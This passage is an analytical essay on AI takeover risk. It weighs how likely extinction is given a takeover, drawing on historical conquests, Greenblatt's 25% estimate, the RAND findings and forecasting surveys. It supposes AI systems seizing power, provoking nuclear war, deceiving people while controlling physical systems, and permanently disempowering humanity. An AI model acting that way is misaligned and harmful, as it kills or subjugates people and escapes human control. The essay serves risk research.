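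These studies could still make overwhelming power look more violent than it is. MacDonald includes only wars in which at least 1,000 people died, so he leaves out cases where the weaker side gave in immediately. In January 1893 a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani of Hawaii, with about 160 American sailors and marines ashore nearby. She yielded to avoid bloodshed, and the only casualty was a wounded policeman. The United States annexed the islands five years later. If weaker peoples often surrender like this when resistance is hopeless, studies that count only wars will miss the mildest conquests.

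On the whole, the threat an attacker faces and its aims explain the killing of civilians better than its strength does. A stronger attacker has less to fear, which weakens one motive for killing. But it may still want the land or hate the people who live there, and its strength makes it easier to act on either motive.

### Rising, falling, or rising and then falling

A simple formula shows how these motives might combine. Let *p* be the attacker's power on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that nobody can resist it. Its fear of the other side is then 1 − *p*. Let *a* be the strength of any other motive that leads to killing, such as a wish for land. If harm is power multiplied by motive, then:

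harm = p × (1 − p + a)

| Power (*p*) | Harm with no motive but fear (*a* = 0) | Harm with a strong further motive (*a* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Real wars are much messier than this, but the formula explains why the research points in different directions. An attacker that kills only out of fear does the most harm at intermediate levels of power, because a weak attacker can't do much harm and a very strong one has little need to. If the attacker also has a strong motive besides fear, harm keeps rising with power. When *p* is 1, the formula reduces to *a*, so the harm depends entirely on what the attacker wants. If even the weakest AI capable of takeover could already kill as many people as it liked, harm might also fall as power increases across the whole range that matters for AI.

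What the argument from conquest shows about AI depends on how harm changes with power. If harm rises with power, the harm done in Mexico is a minimum for the harm AI would do, though we still can't tell whether that harm reaches extinction. If harm falls, the harm done in Mexico is a maximum, so AI would be more likely than Cortés to win but would do less damage. If harm rises and then falls, we have to know where both Cortés and AI are on the curve. In the column for fear alone, for example, an attacker with a power of 0.1 does the same harm as one with 0.9.

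The more easily an AI could win, the fewer people it would need to kill to do so. So people who stress how overwhelming AI would be when arguing that it would cause extinction weaken one of their own reasons for expecting deaths. They can still argue that it would kill everyone for another reason, such as that it would have a use for the whole Earth and be indifferent to the people on it.

Even if a greater advantage in power would make an AI less dangerous, the AI would have to become powerful first, and on the way it might spend some time both dangerous and insecure. Any deaths it caused then would be permanent, even if it later became harmless. Keeping people alive would also take a much larger share of its resources at that stage than later, perhaps several percent instead of a trillionth. The danger might be small if a single AI passed through this stage in a few days, but it would be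 much greater if several AIs of similar strength spent years in it, competing with one another and with human armies.

### Survival without control

Even if a stronger AI would kill fewer people, the survivors could still be permanently disempowered. The small preferences Christiano has in mind might keep people fed and safe without giving them any say over the rest of the world, or even over their own lives. Soares and Yudkowsky compare this kind of survival to drinking poison and being saved by a miracle cure, but left paralysed from the neck down. The comparison is probably too gloomy for some outcomes, since people might live quite comfortably. But Christiano, who is much more hopeful about survival, also thinks an AI takeover would be irreversible, and probably a mistake even if it didn't kill billions.

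Greater power could even make disempowerment more lasting while reducing the number of deaths. Manco Inca could raise an army against the Spaniards because there were too few of them to watch the whole country. An AI so strong that people posed no threat to it could safely leave them alive, but for the same reason they would have no chance of overthrowing it.

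## How likely is extinction if AI takes over, and does the answer change what should be done?

The risk of extinction by takeover is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance of extinction given a takeover. A conquest such as Cortés's is evidence mainly about the first factor. If reading about Mexico leads someone to raise their estimate of the chance of a takeover from 10% to 20%, and they keep the second factor at 25%, their estimate of the extinction risk doubles from 2.5% to 5%.

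The second factor could still change a little, because the conquest makes takeover by a fairly weak AI more believable, and Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI would probably kill more people on its way to power. If the original 10% were all takeovers by very strong AIs, with a 25% chance of extinction, and the added 10% are takeovers by weaker ones, with a 35% chance, the second factor rises from 25% to 30%. But the conquest can't support the 35% figure, because the people of Mexico survived, so that figure has to come from an argument about weak AIs.

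### Greenblatt's 25%

In September 2025, Greenblatt estimated in notes for Redwood Research that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He counts people who willingly become software as alive, so the estimate would be higher if that counted as death.

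| How people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|
| As a by-product of industrial growth | 15% |
| Because the AIs want them dead, or alter them beyond recognition | 4% |
| During the takeover, or to secure it | 5% |
| Total, rounded | About 25% |

Most of his reasoning concerns the first row. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68%, so people survive industrial growth in roughly 70% of takeovers. He raises this a little because some AIs might care much more, and others might not want to expand quickly. He ends with a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity and a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't explain the step from 25% to 15%, but on his figures 15% is also the chance that the AIs have no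 motive to spare anyone.

He also estimates that about half of all people would die in an average takeover. He expects everyone to die in a quarter of takeovers, and about 35% of people to die on average in the rest.

### Why other estimates are higher

The 85% is the easiest of these numbers to dispute, partly because it relies on a kind of trade that many readers will find strange. Greenblatt attributes perhaps 60% of it to trade and 40% to the AIs' own preferences. For example, an AI might later meet aliens who would compensate it for having kept humans alive.

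A commenter on Redwood Research's site accepted the argument's structure but put the chance that AIs would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15%. Most of that was for trade with aliens, and only about 1% was for preferences left over from training. Greenblatt agrees that AIs with all the power and no motive to spare people would end up killing everyone. If we use the commenter's figure and keep the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning, the chance of extinction given a takeover rises from 25% to about 85 or 90%.

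The reader's reason for the 1% is that we should expect the AIs that take over to be worse than average. If developers had managed to make an AI care about people, it probably wouldn't have seized power. Suppose half of all powerful AIs care about people, and 10% of that half take over, compared with 30% of the other half. Then only a quarter of the AIs that take over care about people.

That is a good argument about strong concern for people, but it is much weaker when applied to the slight concern Greenblatt has in mind. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources to keep us alive might seize power just as readily as one that would give up nothing, so a takeover wouldn't show that the AI lacked this concern. The two disagree mainly about whether ordinary training would leave an AI willing to give up that billionth, and nobody can measure this yet.

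Other critics expect more deaths during the takeover itself. One thinks an AI might provoke a nuclear war to weaken its opponents. Greenblatt answered that even a large nuclear war would probably kill less than a quarter of the population.

Christiano's figure is about 50%, although he sometimes describes the outcome as billions of deaths and sometimes as the death of everyone. Soares and Yudkowsky are close to certain that everyone would die. So estimates of the second factor run from about 25% to almost 100%, even among people who all think a takeover is a serious possibility. They disagree about what an AI would want, and studying Cortés would not resolve that disagreement.

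### Could an AI kill everyone if it tried?

In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, studied the narrower question of whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

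The team considered nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. They concluded that some people would most likely survive either ordinary climate change or the use of all the world's nuclear warheads. They couldn't rule out extinction by engineered disease or by deliberate, far more extreme climate change, but they thought either would be immensely difficult to bring about. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

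They also found that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had extinction as an objective, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and could keep operating after society collapsed.

This is useful evidence about an AI that sets out to kill everyone while people still run the world. But an AI that had already taken over would control the physical systems and have nothing left to hide. Much of the difficulty that Vermeer's team found therefore bears on the first factor, the chance of a takeover, and only slightly on the second.

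*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, makes a similar objection. Attackers seldom take power by killing all their opponents. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants (excluding soldiers already killed in the fighting). Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

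The Dutch example also illustrates that the violence of a conquest may be a poor guide to what follows. Jews and other people in the Netherlands faced the same overwhelming force in 1940. During the occupation, the Germans and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, while most other Dutch people survived, because the occupiers had different aims for the two groups.

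Vermeer adds that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. But Greenblatt's largest source of extinction is industrial growth, which an AI could pursue to the point of extinction without wanting to kill anyone, and so without meeting the first of the four requirements. Vermeer's team didn't examine that route. Someone could accept all their findings and still agree with Greenblatt that a takeover has a 25% chance of ending in extinction.

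### Catastrophe and extinction as separate forecasts

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The organisers asked separately about catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for 2100. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

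| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts on AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. They seem to have believed that something about AI makes it more likely to kill the survivors. Skeptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that an AI might use up the resources people need, or make the Earth uninhabitable while adapting the planet to its own purposes.

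The experts' 25% happens to equal Greenblatt's, but it isn't the chance of extinction given a takeover. In the tournament, a takeover that killed few people wouldn't count as a catastrophe, while a terrorist using AI to kill a billion people would, even without a takeover. Dividing one median by another also may not give the ratio that a typical forecaster had in mind.

All these forecasts warrant caution, partly because they date from October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Karger and colleagues report that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had persuaded the other group much, even though the organisers had offered incentives for good arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the forecasts on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025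 and found that the two groups did about equally well. We therefore can't use their track records to choose between their figures for extinction.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. The project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also surveyed the public. When the researchers asked for percentages, the median answer for the risk of extinction was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave different examples, it was 1 in 15 million. The change in question probably affected the experts and superforecasters less than the public, but nobody has established how much less.

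The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer forecasts, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100, again meaning the death of more than 10% of people within five years, at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030. The estimate was 10% if progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. In the rapid case, the experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI. These figures support the idea that more capable AI is more dangerous, but the institute's summary gives no figure for extinction, so we can't tell whether the experts expected catastrophes to become more severe as well as more likely.

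### Extinction "or" disempowerment

Many of the best-known estimates don't separate extinction from permanent disempowerment. AI researchers in a large 2023 survey estimated how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Very different groups have since answered that question or a close variant.

| Who answered | When | Median answer |
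|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | 5% |
| The audience at a public event at Harvard, before it began | Published in 2026 | About 50% |
| 59 people at a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk | February 2026 | 25% |
| 241 AI language models | November 2026 | 10% |

The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which cautions that the audience had chosen to attend and that AI had advanced greatly since 2023. The language models' estimates come from Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The middle 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0 to 70% for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

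None of these numbers can be split into separate probabilities for extinction and for survival without control. Two people could both answer 20% but have quite different beliefs about what a takeover does to people. One might put extinction at 18% and survival without control at 2%, and the other might reverse those figures. A participant in the February 2026 meeting put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and the survey recorded only a single combined number.

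Estimates that cover both extinction and disempowerment are often repeated as if they covered only extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI researchers in 2023 estimated a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years, although that version of the question also covered disempowerment. It also lists individual estimates of "doom", from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, but warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe. The 46% it lists for Christiano was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future soon after building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die at 20%.

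### When does the difference matter?

Greenblatt thinks the chance that an AI takeover would cause extinction should change few decisions. In his view, someone who lowered their estimate from 90% to 10% shouldn't act very differently, because people would lose control of the future in either case.

Whether he is right depends on how bad disempowerment is compared with extinction. If we give extinction a badness of 100, we can work out the average badness of a takeover under each estimate.

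| Badness of disempowerment with survivors | Average if extinction is 10% likely | Average if extinction is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 91 | 99 |
| 50 | 55 | 95 |
| 10 | 19 | 91 |

Someone who cares mostly about what humanity might achieve over millions of years will be near the top row, where the two estimates give almost the same severity. People who mainly want their families to live will be nearer the bottom, where the higher estimate makes a takeover almost five times as bad as the lower one does. One participant in the discussion of Soares's 2023 essay thought most people were in this second group. Someone who expects the AI to treat survivors cruelly might score disempowerment above 100, and then a lower chance of extinction would make a takeover worse.

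Even in the bottom row, Greenblatt has a point about efforts to prevent a takeover. If the chance of a takeover is 20%, an average badness of 19 is equivalent to a 3.8% chance of extinction, which would justify enormous efforts. His claim is weaker when prevention would itself lead to many deaths. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by ten years would cut the chance of a takeover from 20% to 10%, but would also lead to 500 million deaths that better medicine could have prevented. The delay would prevent 200 million deaths if a takeover kills a quarter of people on average, and 720 million if it kills 90%. For someone who counts only the lives of people alive today, whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the estimate of how many people a takeover would kill.

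A lower figure can also sound more reassuring than it should. When Christiano argued for 50%, another participant worried that readers would imagine people living long, happy lives under a slightly kind AI in the other half of cases. Readers might then prefer the gamble to a long delay in which they would die of old age. Christiano replied that he had plainly said people would lose control of the future, and that a 50% chance of killing everyone is practically as alarming as a 95% chance. The other participant found this puzzling, since 95% is nearly twice 50%.

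The worry is reasonable, but describing what survival might be like would address it. Soares, who expects extinction, and Greenblatt, who thinks it unlikely, agree that a takeover would at best leave humanity in something like the position of zoo animals. The 25% figure is unlikely to comfort someone who also hears this.

Overstating the chance of extinction is also risky. A commenter on Soares's essay compared it to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill every human being. People who learn that this is false may stop trusting the activists about floods and droughts. Similarly, people can reply to the claim that AI will kill everyone by saying that killing everyone would be very hard, which is what Vermeer's team found. Someone who has heard only about extinction could take that finding as a reason not to worry about AI, although the team never studied whether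 an AI could take control.

The second factor matters most when people choose between preventing a takeover and limiting the damage from one. If a takeover were certain to kill everyone, shelters and stores of food would be useless after one. On Greenblatt's figures, they might save some people. With a 20% chance of takeover, the total chance of extinction is 5%, and only one of those five percentage points comes from killing during the takeover or to secure it. Shelters that prevented extinction in half of those cases would cut the total to 4.5%, while halving the chance of a takeover would cut it to 2.5%. Shelters would do little against an AI that already controlled the planet's energy. But they might save lives if an AI tried to take over and failed, which this calculation leaves out.

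People might also try to bargain with an AI, for instance by offering it resources in return for not seizing power. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI, which wouldn't delay its industrial growth to keep people alive, might be more willing than other AIs to accept such an offer. But people would have to make the deal while they still had something to offer and some way to enforce it. After a takeover, only the AI's own preferences, or other powerful parties that cared about us, would stop it from breaking a promise to spare everyone.

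Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures are easier to justify than a shelter built only for an AI takeover, because they would protect people even if no AI ever tried to take power.
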